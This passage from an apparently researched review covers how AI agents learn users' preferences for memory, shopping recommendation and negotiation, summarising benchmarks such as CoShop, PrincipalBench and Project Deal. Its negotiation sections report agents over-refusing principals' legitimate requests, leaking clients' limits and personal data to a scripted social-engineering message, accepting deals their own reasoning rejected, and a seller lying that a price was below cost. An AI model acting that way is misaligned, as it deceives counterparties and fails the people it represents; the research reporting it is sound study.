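| Average | 55.2% | 15.7% | 68.0% |

Gemini usually recognised the change when asked about it, but was much less reliable when a question assumed the old fact was still true, as real questions often do. Both general models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

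CUPMEM updates old memories when new information arrives, before anyone asks a question. It checks memories on the same subject and related ones, and keeps each, replaces it, or marks it as outdated or uncertain. The gain over GPT-4o-mini alone, which averaged 8.7%, is large. But it was smallest on ordinary requests, which are the closest to everyday use, and CUPMEM did worse than Gemini on them.

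Memory systems often fail to use new information even when they retrieve it. Chao and colleagues found that LightMem, an existing memory system, retrieved the new evidence for 68% to 78% of questions but still failed most of the time. When it stored new evidence, it often had access to the conflicting old entry, but it marked only 3.3% of those entries as needing an update. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash received all the relevant passages and still failed 36 of 306 questions. Automated judges attributed 16 of those failures to outdated information, though human annotators tended to attribute failures to outdated information less often.

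A remembered preference can also be current but irrelevant to the task. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) gave eight models memories of users' personal habits, then unrelated professional tasks. The memories changed the tool settings that all eight models chose. For instance, an agent that remembers that a user is thrifty at home might pick the cheapest option for a client who needs the safest one.

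Simply replacing old preferences with new ones would therefore cause errors too. *CAPTURE* (2026) distinguishes abrupt changes, gradual changes that emerge over three to five pieces of evidence, preferences that alternate, and pairs of preferences that each apply in a different setting. Someone who orders a salad after months of curries may have changed diet, may eat lightly every summer, or may be ordering for a colleague. *CAPTURE* includes conversations with 40 people over two to three weeks, and counts only users' own messages as evidence, so an assistant's remarks cannot become a user's preference. Its labels do not cover whether the assistant should have asked the user before updating its memory. In the lamp example, the user could confirm her address in a few seconds, while recovering a parcel sent to her old apartment could take days.

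## Recommendation for users who do not yet know what they want

Someone buying a first pair of hiking boots knows their size and budget, but may never have thought about how deep the tread should be. If a shopping assistant asks, the answer will be a guess. Many users of shopping assistants are probably in this position, since people tend to want advice on things they rarely buy.

### How shopping assistants learn preferences

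ChatGPT's shopping research, which OpenAI launched in November 2025, combines questions with examples. According to OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025), the assistant first asks about details such as the budget, who the item is for and which features matter. It can also draw on ChatGPT's memory, so it may consider that someone looking for a laptop plays games. It then searches the web for a few minutes and shows products as it finds them. The user can mark any of them "Not interested" or "More like this", and the search adjusts. It ends with a buyer's guide to the main differences and trade-offs.

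OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 mini for this and judged it by the percentage of suggested products that met the user's requirements, such as price, colour and material. This test suits users who arrive with a full list of requirements, but it doesn't measure whether the questions and buttons brought out requirements a user had not listed.

OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, a help page from autumn 2026, describes a quicker process. When a message suggests that the user wants to buy something, ChatGPT shows products based on the request, its memory and any standing instructions. OpenAI gives the example of a person who wants a goofy dog costume and has said they dislike clowns. ChatGPT may leave out clown costumes, though this person might have liked one on a dog. The user can correct the mistake only after noticing that clown costumes are missing.

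In March, OpenAI also introduced visual browsing in ChatGPT for shoppers who are "still deciding" (*Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT*, 2026). In October, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*, it allowed answers to include interactive side-by-side comparisons and added a button that shows clothes on the user's own photo.

Amazon relies more on what it already knows about the customer. In May 2026 it renamed its assistant Rufus to Alexa for Shopping. Rufus had helped over 300 million customers the year before. Alexa for Shopping learns from customers' purchases, browsing and conversations with Alexa on other devices. In one of Amazon's examples, a customer types in an error code from a dishwasher without giving the make. The assistant identifies it as a Bosch because the customer once asked about detergent for it.

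Customers can tell Amazon's assistant about their family, pets or diet, and ask what it knows about them. In an example from the trade publication PPC Land, a shopper mentions three dogs and a small apartment, and later search results reflect both. For people new to a type of product, the assistant can write a guide that compares features, prices and reviews.

*Microsoft Bing Shopping Personalizing Search Results With Questions* (Schwartz, 2026) relayed a report in November 2026 that Bing's Shopping tab was asking some users three questions and then showing results based on their answers. Schwartz couldn't reproduce the test, so it may have reached few people. When a system asks questions before showing any products, shoppers can tell it only what they already know.

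### What shoppers do with the suggestions

Surveys suggest that many people use these assistants and then check the answers. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, surveyed 846 US consumers in late 2025. Of those who had used AI to help with a recent purchase, 54% said they needed to check everything it told them, and 62% said its information had wasted their time. According to KOAA's *AI shopping assistants growing in popularity, but consumer trust still lags*, the commerce intelligence company Product.ai found that 43% of online shoppers use AI to help them shop, but that 86% verify its recommendations elsewhere before buying.

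*AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands* (Broderick, 2026) reports that shoppers reject about six in ten of the products that AI assistants suggest. This sounds worse than it is, because a shopper who happily buys one of five suggestions has rejected 80% of them. What people do after a bad suggestion is a better sign of trouble. In a survey of 2,000 people in the UK and the US, commissioned by Nosto, which sells personalisation software to retailers, 69% of those who had received irrelevant suggestions stopped using the assistant and searched elsewhere (Tarre, *Shoppers embrace AI assistants but ditch poor advice*, 2026).

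Surveys disagree more about handing over the decision. In a Gartner survey of 322 US consumers in January 2026, 31% would let AI narrow their choices of household supplies, but no more than 11% would let it make the purchase decision, even for cheap products like these. KOAA reports that an Accenture survey of more than 25,000 people found that 74% would trust a personal AI agent more than their best friend to buy something for them. But that survey covered only active AI users, and someone can trust an agent more than a friend without wanting either to buy things for them.

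None of these figures separates doubts about the assistant's facts from doubts about whether a product suits the shopper. A survey would probably count shoppers as double-checking whether they were confirming the assistant's price on the retailer's site or reading reviews to find out what matters in a boot, even though those reading reviews are still forming a preference.

### Preferences that form during the choice

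The idea that people often work out what they want while choosing is much older than language models. Baruch Fischhoff argued for it in 1991 in *Value elicitation: is there anything in there?*, and James Bettman, Mary Frances Luce and John Payne wrote about constructive consumer choice in 1998. In Saracay and colleagues' summary of this work, people construct their preferences through interaction, from what they encounter and learn along the way, rather than starting with formed preferences that someone only has to retrieve.

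Methods that update beliefs about a user's weights assume that the user already has these weights and knows them. A novice hiker has no weight on lug depth, the height of the rubber blocks on a boot's sole, so the assistant has nothing to estimate yet. If asked about it, the hiker would answer at random, and the answer wouldn't help identify suitable boots. The question becomes useful if the assistant first explains that deep lugs grip mud and loose ground.

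In such a case, the hiker may already want dry feet and safe footing, and lack only the knowledge that connects those goals to a product. The explanation then helps the hiker find an answer that was already right. This seems to fit lug depth. With style, there seems to be no right answer beforehand, and two equally honest presentations could leave the same person wanting different things. The difference matters for testing, because an experimenter can score an assistant against the user's true preference only if there is one.

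### A model of what users can answer

Saracay and colleagues built a model of such users, CoPref, which in practice follows the first account. Each simulated user has a target item and prefers the target's value on every feature. But the user begins with opinions on only some features, which make up their preference state, and can answer questions and judge products only on features in that state.

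Users who don't know that an attribute matters can neither ask for it nor use it to choose among the results. For example, a novice asks for hiking boots in a certain size, price range and colour, and the assistant returns a well-researched list. Because the novice doesn't realise that boots can run narrow or wide, they can't tell the assistant to look for a wide pair, and they have no reason to choose one if it is on the list.

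The requirements for adding a feature to the preference state depend on the feature's type. These types come from a scheme that economists have used since the 1970s to classify product features by what consumers need to judge them.

| Type of feature | What the user needs | Possible example for boots | What the assistant can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Nothing further | Price | Ask a question, show an example or explain |
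| Experience | To see real options | How bulky a boot should look | Show an example |
| Credence | Some technical knowledge | Lug depth | Explain |

Bing's three opening questions can cover only search features. ChatGPT's product buttons and virtual try-on help with experience features. Amazon's guides could help with credence features if they explain the features rather than just list them.

Saracay and colleagues acknowledge two simplifications in the model. One suitable message is always enough to form a preference, whereas a real person might look at examples, realise they need an explanation, and then want to see the examples again. The simulated user also never forgets or revises a preference. Both assumptions make the assistant's job easier. And because the target is fixed from the start, the assistant's examples and explanations cannot change what the user ends up wanting, as they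 can with real people.

### The sweater study

To check the model against human behavior, Saracay and colleagues had 25 participants imagine shopping for a sweater with an AI agent. In each of ten rounds, participants saw a direct question about one feature, such as the neckline, material or price. They could answer, say that they didn't care, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Those who asked for help received it and then saw the question again.

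All 25 people needed help at some point. Fourteen wanted only one kind, either examples or explanations, and the other 11 wanted examples for some features and explanations for others. People stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after getting an explanation, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written.

People also differed in which features they needed help with. Gender was the only feature that belonged to the same type for everyone. People rarely asked for explanations, and most of their requests were about a few technical features, such as shoulder style. A shop therefore can't use the same three lists of features for every customer, though it can probably guess which features will puzzle people.

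The study is better evidence that people can't answer every question than that the help gave them a real preference. Any text in the answer box counted as a preference, and some participants may have typed something just to move on. The study had no comparison group that saw the question again without help. The participants were also mostly young, were recruited by word of mouth and weren't buying anything, so we can't tell from the study whether the preferences they formed would have lasted until a sweater they had ordered arrived.

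### The CoShop benchmark

Saracay and colleagues then used CoPref to test shopping agents in a benchmark called CoShop. It has three catalogues, with 37,570 H&M fashion items, 26,637 films from MovieLens and 39,050 books from Goodreads. For each one, the researchers based 100 simulated users on real people. The target is the last item that the person bought or, for films and books, the last one they rated at least four stars out of five. Each test has four stages:

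1. Conversation. The agent has up to five turns, in which it can search the catalogue, ask up to 20 questions and show up to 10 items.
2. Research. The agent searches more thoroughly and can retrieve up to 250 items.
3. Report. It recommends five items and describes them.
4. Selection. The user picks one item, judging only by the features in their preference state.

The agent succeeds only if the user picks the target item. A user who has learned too little may choose another item even when the target is on the list.

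At the start, the average user has opinions on about 4 of the 37 relevant features for clothes, 2 of 88 for films and 4 of 88 for books. To set these starting opinions, the researchers added features at random and stopped just before gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, could find the target from the research stage alone.

The same model plays the user. It writes each message from the current preference state only, so it can't reveal a preference that the user has not yet formed. Most simulators instead give a language model a persona and let it improvise. The model also identifies which features each of the agent's questions, examples or explanations refers to. It did this correctly for 94% of example items but only 74% of questions, so an agent may get no credit for a good question or get credit for one it didn't ask.

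The researchers tried to remove these errors by making agents name the feature in a fixed format, but the models then did far worse because they made up feature names. For example, they wrote "color" when the catalogue's label was "perceived_colour_master_name".

The benchmark's method of assigning feature types is more debatable. It compares each person's purchases or ratings with the catalogue. If a reader chooses fantasy far more often than its share of the catalogue predicts, the genre counts as a search feature, which the reader can state when asked. If the reader chooses it at about the catalogue's rate, it counts as an experience feature. If the genre is rare in the catalogue or the reader tends to avoid it, it counts as a credence feature.

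As a result, all 100 readers need an explanation before they can have a preference about the author, presumably because any one author is rare among 39,050 books. All 100 clothes shoppers need to see an example before they know whether they want something waterproof. Most real people could answer either question straight away, so the benchmark probably understates how much an agent can learn by asking.

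### What happened in the tests

Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94.3% across the three catalogues when it had all the user's preferences from the start, but 27.6% when it had to learn them in conversation. The table shows the percentage of users who picked the target and the average percentage of relevant features on which they had a preference by the end of the conversation.

| Model | Clothes | Films | Books | Preferences formed |
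|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 42% | 46% | 20% | 44% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 21% | 6% | 33% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 23% | 8% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 35% | 11% | 28% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 15% | 1% | 23% |

No model in the benchmark succeeded more than 56% of the time in any catalogue, though recommending random or popular items succeeded at most 1% of the time. GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, had the best average because it helped users form the most preferences. The benchmark came out before the GPT-6 models, and newer models may do better.

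These percentages don't estimate how many real customers would be satisfied. Someone who bought a particular grey cardigan might have been just as happy with another one, but CoShop would count recommending the other one as a failure. The comparisons between conditions are more useful.

In one of these comparisons, every feature was a search feature, so asking about any feature could reveal the user's preference. GPT-5.2 then averaged 57.0%, about twice its 27.7% in the normal test. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from users who can't answer every question. But GPT-5.2 still failed 43% of the time with users who could answer every question, probably in part because 20 questions can't cover 88 features.

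### Poor reports and undeveloped preferences

An agent can list the target and still fail because its report describes the item badly or the user doesn't know enough to recognise it. In the clothes catalogue, GPT-5.2 listed the target for 65% of users, but only 56% picked it. Saracay and colleagues separated the two causes by replaying the final choice.

The first test replaced the agent's report with complete descriptions of the same five items, generated by a program from the catalogue. The user's preference state stayed the same, so any improvement had to come from the better report. Accuracy rose considerably for gpt-oss-120b but only a little for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 mini. The second test kept the complete descriptions and also gave the user the full set of preferences. Accuracy rose again, and for every model except gpt-oss-120b, this second change accounted for most of the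 gap between how often the agent listed the target and how often the user picked it.

However, most failures happened earlier. GPT-5.2 left the target off its list for 35% of clothes shoppers and 94% of readers. Undeveloped preferences also contribute to these failures, because an agent can't search for a feature the user hasn't thought to mention.

With complete descriptions and full preferences, users also picked the target much more often than the agents had ranked it first. Well-informed users were therefore better than the agents at making the final choice. This is consistent with Gartner's finding that far more people would let AI narrow their choices than let it decide.

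The transcripts suggest several reasons why users learned so little. No model volunteered a technical explanation, although the prompt had summarised the three types of feature. The prompt also stated that the user's attention was limited, which may have discouraged the models from explaining more. People seem to want explanations from such tools. *67% of shoppers want AI to explain products, not buy them* reports on a survey of 400 online consumers by Lucidworks, which sells search software to retailers.

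Missing explanations can't account for most of the problem, though, because credence features make up only about 25% of the relevant features for clothes, 15% for books and 10% for films. Experience features are much more common, at 59% for clothes and around 80% for films, and the agents handled these poorly even though they showed plenty of examples. They tended to describe an item by repeating what the user had already asked for. In 35% of GPT-4.1 mini's conversations, the user asked for more detail about an item and learned nothing new. In 47% of Claude Haiku 4.5's conversations, the agent showed an item that wasn't in the catalogue.

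Saracay and colleagues tested a crude remedy for the thin descriptions. During the conversation, they replaced the agent's description of each item with one that mentioned every feature in the catalogue. With GPT-4.1 mini, users formed 61% of their preferences, up from 44%, and accuracy rose from 36% to 46%. For clothes, users formed 73% of their preferences, close to the maximum of about 75% without explanations.

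A real shopper would gain less from this, because the simulated user takes in every feature of every item. Few people would read 77 facts about one jumper, let alone about several in a row. To help people as much, an agent would have to pick out the two or three features the shopper hasn't mentioned that are most likely to matter.

Access to the user's history, which Amazon's assistant relies on heavily, did not help. When GPT-4.1 mini could see a user's past ratings or purchases, its average accuracy fell from 36% to 24%, and users formed fewer preferences during the conversation. The model may have relied on the history instead of finding out more about the current purchase. But the researchers tested this only on GPT-4.1 mini and gpt-oss-120b, and Amazon has far richer records, including past conversations.

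### Asking less and searching more

There is a good case for an assistant that searches extensively and asks few questions. People have limited patience for answering them, but a program can easily read hundreds of product pages. Seeing products also gives shoppers something to react to, and they can dismiss one in a second. If a wrong guess is that easy to correct, guessing first can be better than asking, as it was for the traveller who could switch hotels for free.

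Questions can also waste time. In CoShop, GPT-5.2 used 20% of its questions to confirm things users had already said. One user wanted a popular ensemble film from the 1970s or 80s with a strong adult female lead and only mild action. GPT-5.2 spent several turns asking how strict each requirement was, and by question ten it was asking whether an ensemble with one prominent woman would do.

GPT-5.2 came closest to favouring search over conversation. It ended 37% of its conversations after two turns and then did more research than any other model. GPT-4.1 mini did the reverse. The table gives medians, averaged over the three catalogues.

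| Model | Turns | Questions | Examples shown | Items retrieved in research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2.7 | 9.0 | 6.0 | 190 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.7 | 8.2 | 5.3 | 107 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.0 | 9.5 | 6.3 | 96 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.0 | 6.5 | 4.7 | 52 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.0 | 7.6 | 7.8 | 40 |

GPT-5.2's approach worked best for clothes, where it beat GPT-4.1 mini by 14 points. For films and books, GPT-4.1 mini was more than twice as accurate as GPT-5.2. This may be because film viewers and readers start with fewer opinions for a longer search to uncover. Clothes shoppers begin with opinions on about a tenth of the relevant features, compared with about 2% for film viewers and 4% for readers.

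The comparison is loose because the two models differ in many other ways. GPT-5.2 asked slightly more questions than GPT-4.1 mini, but in fewer turns. GPT-4.1 mini more often showed products and waited for a reaction. So the results are evidence against ending the conversation early, but they don't show that an agent needs to ask more questions.

The benchmark also makes searching look worse than it is. Each user starts just short of the point where gpt-oss-120b could find the target unaided, so pure search is bound to do badly, at least with that model. Many real requests, such as one for a replacement charger for a particular phone, give the assistant enough information to find the product. CoShop also doesn't penalise an agent for taking up all five turns of the user's time.

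The most promising approach for the novice hiker is probably to search first and use the results to start the conversation. The assistant could show three boots that differ in width and tread, explain in a sentence what each difference means on a trail, and ask where the hiker plans to walk. This takes one turn, and the hiker would be able to answer the question.

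## Negotiating for someone whose wishes must first be learned

A hiker shown a list of recommended boots can reject them all, but someone who sends an agent to bargain gives up that final check, because the agent can commit them to a deal. The agent also needs to know more than a shopping assistant, which only has to work out which boots the hiker would like best. To answer an offer, the agent has to know how much money an item is worth to the person it represents, and their reservation price, the limit beyond which they would rather have no deal.

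### What Project Deal measured

In December 2025, Anthropic ran an office market called Project Deal. Claude asked the 69 employees who took part what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. Anthropic turned the answers into separate instructions for each agent and gave each employee $100 to spend. In a channel of the company's messaging system, a program then repeatedly picked agents at random to take turns. On its turn, an agent could post an item, make an offer or close a deal.

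The employees exchanged goods based on only one of the four parallel markets, and they learned which one after filling in a survey. In that market every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, and the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Another market also used only Opus. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting an agent that ran on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Because the models were assigned at random, differences between people can't explain the gaps between the models' results. The p-values are how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large if the two models were equally good.

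| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 points higher | 0.057 |
| Price of the same item when selling | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price of the same item when buying | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

The average item sold for $20.05, so the price gaps are 12% or 13% of a typical price. These gaps are a little less reliable than the gap in the number of deals, because agents chose whom to trade with and Opus may have found partners who were more eager to trade.

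The participants didn't seem to notice any of this. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. They also reviewed what they had bought and sold in all four markets and ranked the results. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result, a split that chance could easily produce.

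Anthropic worries that people with weaker agents may lose out without realising it. But the rankings come closer than the prices to measuring whether an agent got its principal the right things, because the prices measure how well it haggled. Two extra deals don't benefit someone who didn't much want the goods, and saving $2.45 matters less than getting a book one will read. Both models worked from the same interviews, so they may have understood people about equally well. The survey was too small to tell whether people overlooked a real loss or cared about something other than price.

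Some participants told their agents to bargain hard. The sellers among them got about $6 more for their items, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher, perhaps because their items were worth more. After allowing for that, the difference shrank to about $1, which could be chance. Buyers who gave this instruction didn't pay less, and sellers who gave it weren't clearly more likely to sell. The agents did follow instructions about style. When one participant asked for an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, the agent stayed in character from the listing to the final deal.

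All the participants were Anthropic employees who had volunteered and were trading with colleagues. One asked to be thought of as nice and not as a haggler. Because the same person's agent ran on different models, the results can show that one model out-bargains another under the same instructions, but not how the public would fare or what happens when the counterparty is a company with a reason to exploit the agent. The 46% of participants who said they would pay for such a service are also a poor guide to demand, given the sample.

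### How much an agent learns in five minutes

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel to Project Deal published in September, measured how well the agents understood their principals, which Project Deal had not done. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away. They chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, then sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. Each person also ranked ten books, and the agent's ranking matched its principal's on 61% of pairs.

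Ten books make 45 pairs, so the agent agreed with its principal on about 27 of them. A random ranking would agree on 22 or 23. Anthropic considers the agent's result surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but the agent was still wrong about nearly two pairs in five. Some of the disagreement may arise because people who rank books they haven't read are partly forming their preferences as they go, and might rank them differently a week later.

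The agents haggled competently, but according to Anthropic, their limited knowledge of their principals was the main thing holding the market back. The company also reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the model again made more difference to negotiating outcomes than the instructions did. This is better evidence than Project Deal gave about instructions, because participants there had chosen their own. A stronger model can get better terms, but that doesn't help much if the agent is trying to get the wrong book.

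### When every combination has its own value

When each person gets one book, an agent needs at most a ranking. In other markets, it needs to know far more. In a combinatorial auction, people bid on combinations of items, called bundles, because some things are worth more together. A pair of loudspeakers might be worth $100 to someone who would pay only $20 for either one alone. If that person bids $50 on each and wins just one, they may pay $50 for something worth $20 to them. They can avoid that risk by placing a single bid on the pair.

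A weighted sum can't represent this preference, because it would value the pair at $40. The bidder needs a separate value for every bundle, and the number of bundles grows quickly with the number of items. Ten items make 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 bundles, too many to expect anyone to value on a form.

Auction designers use proxies, programs that question a bidder and then bid for them. The auctioneer collects from each proxy a list of bundles and their value to the bidder, and finds the division of items with the highest total value. It then checks through each proxy whether the bidder is satisfied at the current prices. If some are not, their proxies gather more information and the auctioneer tries again.

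A traditional proxy starts with an empty list and asks two types of question. In a demand query, it offers the bidder a bundle at a price and asks whether they would prefer a different one. In a value query, it asks what a bundle is worth to them. When the bidder names a preferred bundle, the proxy asks for its value, then removes one item at a time and asks again to find out which items the value depends on. This eventually gives the exact answer, but with six items, a single bundle can take six value queries.

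Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, let a language model fill in what the bidder hasn't said. One of their simulated bidders is Cecilia, a digital artist at an auction of six Apple products. Her proxy goes through these steps:

1. It reads a description of the auction and asks one open question, such as which electronics she is interested in and how much she would pay. Cecilia answers that she mainly wants an Apple Pencil Pro, for up to $120, and would consider a bundle with an iPad if it helped her art.
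2. The model estimates from this answer what each possible bundle is worth to her. The proxy reports only 75% of each estimate, so that a generous guess doesn't commit her to overpaying. If the model puts an iPad Air and a Pencil Pro at $720, the proxy reports $540.
3. The auctioneer uses all the reported values to propose a division of the items, with prices.
4. The model looks at Cecilia's share and decides whether to accept it for her, ask a value query or ask a demand query.
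5. Her answers replace the guesses for the bundles they concern. The model revises its other guesses from time to time, and the auction repeats from the third step.

The researchers measured efficiency, the total value the bidders got from their items as a share of the highest total possible. The table shows how many exchanges each bidder had with their proxy before efficiency reached 75%.

| Proxy | Exchanges needed |
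|---|---|
| Traditional | 10 |
| Language model chooses the queries | about 10 |
| Language model also guesses the missing values | 4 |
| Language model also asks an open question first | 2 |

This is the source of the claim that the proxy reached "approximately efficient" outcomes with a fifth as many queries. The gain came from guessing the values of bundles that nobody had asked about, and the open-ended question improved those guesses. Letting the model choose the queries made almost no difference.

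The guesses are less useful for recovering the remaining quarter of the possible value, so Huang and colleagues built a hybrid that uses the language model for ten rounds, then switches to the traditional questions and gradually phases out the guesses. It improved as quickly at the start and reached the best possible division. Conversation gives a rough idea of someone's values quickly but is slower at determining them exactly. In a separate test of learning one bidder's values exactly, the traditional proxy finished about ten steps sooner.

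No people took part. GPT-4o-mini played both the proxies and the 27 bidders, and each bidder answered truthfully. Such bidders can be artificial. In Cecilia's description, compatible products raise the amount she would pay by 20% to 30%, yet the iPad Air and the Pencil Pro together are worth $720 to her, exactly the sum of their separate values. In one published example, the model valued an iPad Air with an older pencil at $612, only $12 more than the iPad alone, because it took 10% off the whole bundle for the inferior pencil.

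A proxy running on the model that derived these values might well guess them more easily than a real artist's. Gemini 1.5 Flash derived broadly similar values from the same descriptions, so they aren't specific to one model. But a human bidder has no such written description, and may never have thought about how much an older pencil adds to the value of an iPad.

### When the agent has the preferences exactly

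Even if the interview goes perfectly and the agent has its principal's utility function in writing, it could still make bad deals. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) tested this in a supply chain, with a seller and a buyer negotiating the number of units to deliver and the total payment. The prompts gave both agents the formulas for their profits and told them to reject any contract that would lose money.

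The seller pays $30 to make each unit, and the buyer resells units at $60. Only the buyer knows whether average demand is 80 units or 40. The buyer's expected profit is $60 times the number of units it can expect to sell, minus its payment to the seller. Suppose demand averages 40 and the seller offers 60 units for $2,500. Given how much demand varies in the experiment, the buyer would sell just under 40 units on average, for about $2,395, and lose about $105. A careless buyer who assumed all 60 units would sell would expect a profit of $1,100.

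Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each bargained against a copy of themselves in 2,160 of the study's 9,840 negotiations, which also included variations on this setup. The three weakest models made a deal that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations. The rate was 0.6% for the three mid-range models and zero for the three flagships (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max).

Nearly all the losses came from the two models that don't reason before answering, GPT-4o-mini (a loss rate of 36.2%) and Qwen2.5-14B (20.0%). The third weak model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, can reason and had a loss rate of 2.9%. In 79% of the losing deals, the buyer paid more than its expected revenue, as in the example. Since the two non-reasoning models are also the oldest of the nine, the experiment can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of other improvements.

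The flagships avoided losses but didn't press their advantage as far as they could. Each agent had a discount factor, which measures its patience. A deal loses 10% of its value with each round of delay at a factor of 0.9, and 60% at 0.4. A patient party can hold out longer, so theory gives it most of the gain. When the buyer had 0.9 and the seller 0.4, buyers should have received about 91% of the gain, but they received 71% on average. With the factors reversed, buyers should have received about 13% but got 40%. All nine models reached splits closer to even than theory predicts, so a principal in a strong position would be giving money away without having chosen to.

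The vendor also affected the split. With identical instructions and the same model on both sides, the buyer's average share was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's. Liang and Xu also paired different models, and GPT-5.2 earned $931 on average when it sold to GPT-5-mini, compared with $680 when the roles were reversed. That agrees with Project Deal, where the stronger Claude model got better prices. This pattern did not hold across vendors. Qwen3-Max, a flagship, kept only 27% of the gain when it sold to the other two flagships. A firm choosing a negotiator would therefore benefit from testing it in the role it will play and against models from other companies.

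A model can also work out the right decision and then act against it. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, had ten models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, bargain over the price of a single item. In 270 negotiations between copies of Claude Sonnet 5, agents tried 13 times to accept an offer worse than no deal. In one case, the item was worth $41.40 to the buyer and the seller asked for $55. In its private explanation, the buyer calculated a loss of $13.60 and concluded that it should reject the offer, but it chose to accept.

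In 11 of the 13 cases, the model recommended rejection in its explanation. In the other two, it wrongly described the offer as profitable. A safeguard in the experiment blocked every one of these deals. The models ran with low reasoning effort, which may have left them too little room to check the arithmetic before acting. Whatever the cause, an ordinary program can prevent this error by comparing the price with the limit. But if the interview produced the wrong limit, the program will block good deals or let bad ones through.

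### What to tell the counterparty

An agent that knows its principal's limit holds information the other side could exploit. Chat models learn to help whoever they are talking to, and in a negotiation that is the other side. Li and Shi (2026) built a benchmark around this conflict, PrincipalBench, which they present in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* Li works at Pine AI, which sells agents that negotiate bills by phone. In the paper's running example, a woman asks $15,000 for a used car but would accept $12,000, and she wants to keep the lower figure private.

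| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Leaking | The buyer asks for her minimum, and the agent gives it |
| Giving in | The buyer threatens to leave, and the agent accepts $11,500 |
| Weakening her position | The agent mentions that she seems keen to sell |
| Leaking in a document | The agent writes an advertisement that mentions $12,000 |
| Exposing third parties | Asked who else saw an incident, an agent acting for a witness gives names |
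| Refusing too much | She asks for a summary of her own notes, and the agent treats them as secret |

Needless refusals count as failures because an agent could otherwise avoid leaks by refusing everything. Nine of the 13 models failed in fewer than 20% of trials, and their failures were split fairly evenly between leaks and needless refusals. GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-27B failed in 54% to 75% of trials. These three refused a legitimate request in 67% of trials and leaked in only 3%. GLM-4.6's failure rate fell between those of the two groups.

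The researchers wrote a prompt with seven rules for loyal behaviour, such as treating the counterparty as a stranger whose urgency may be a tactic, and declining questions without naming what is being withheld. With this prompt, Qwen3-32B's failure rate fell from 25% to 12%, but the nine better models showed no clear improvement as a group, and the over-refusing ones got worse. The prompt also led agents to mistake their own principals for the counterparty. In a test of 12 such cases, labelling each message with its sender reduced wrong refusals from nine to three.

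Li and Shi also tried several kinds of training, but each one that improved results on leaks worsened them on refusals, or the reverse. They argue that this trade-off is a structural limit, but their evidence is too thin to show that, since the main comparisons use 36 scenarios and the training experiments used models with about 8 billion parameters. They also point to a related trade-off at Anthropic, which had trained Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and resistance to hostile agents and found that this training had contributed to dishonesty. Without it, Opus 4.8 was more honest but easier to scam and worse at getting good deals.

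The harm from a leak depends on how the counterparty uses it. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) measured this with a second benchmark, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, in which agents act for a simulated principal in tasks such as pursuing refunds, disputing bills and selling belongings. If the agent reveals its principal's limit, the scripted counterparty offers exactly that amount and won't move. A simple rule-based agent secured an average of 70% of the available gain, but none when the only change was an added sentence stating the limit.

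The 17 language models tested revealed their client's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations, and all but one revealed it more often than they accepted a deal beyond it. In one example, an agent wrote that its client would complain to the state unless the internet provider paid at least $145, and the provider paid exactly $145. Some agents also disclosed personal information. When a message claimed that a compliance check required a passport number and home address, Gemma 4 12B supplied both.

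Liu designed this counterparty to be ruthless, whereas current language models often fail to exploit the other side's limit even when they have learned it. Experiments by Erdogan and colleagues suggest that they exploit it at least some of the time. In one version, the seller made a single offer that the buyer could only accept or refuse. With all ten models, sellers earned more when they alone knew the buyer's exact value than when both sides knew only that a profitable price existed.

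Silence can also hurt both sides, because they can't find a good exchange if neither reveals what it wants. In another of these experiments, two agents swapped two kinds of goods. Each knew either how the other ranked the goods or exactly how much the other valued each one. With exact values instead of rankings, GPT-6 Sol's combined gains fell from 98% to 91% of the maximum, partly because the agents used the extra detail to demand more for themselves. Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 72% to 86%. With ten kinds of goods, exact values helped nine of the ten models, presumably because good trades were harder to find.

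A sensible rule for an agent representing one person is to share that person's priorities but keep their limits private. Someone selling a bicycle loses little if the buyer learns that she cares more about a quick pickup than about cash, but she can lose a lot if the buyer learns that she would take $40. An agent can keep limits private without lying, though agents sometimes do lie. In one negotiation, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of $22.40 told the buyer that $25 was below cost, while noting in its private explanation that this price would yield a profit of $2.60. The buyer believed it, and the two failed to agree on $26, a price that would have suited both. An agent can also estimate what the counterparty values without being told, or both sides can confide in a neutral mediator.

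### When to go back to the principal

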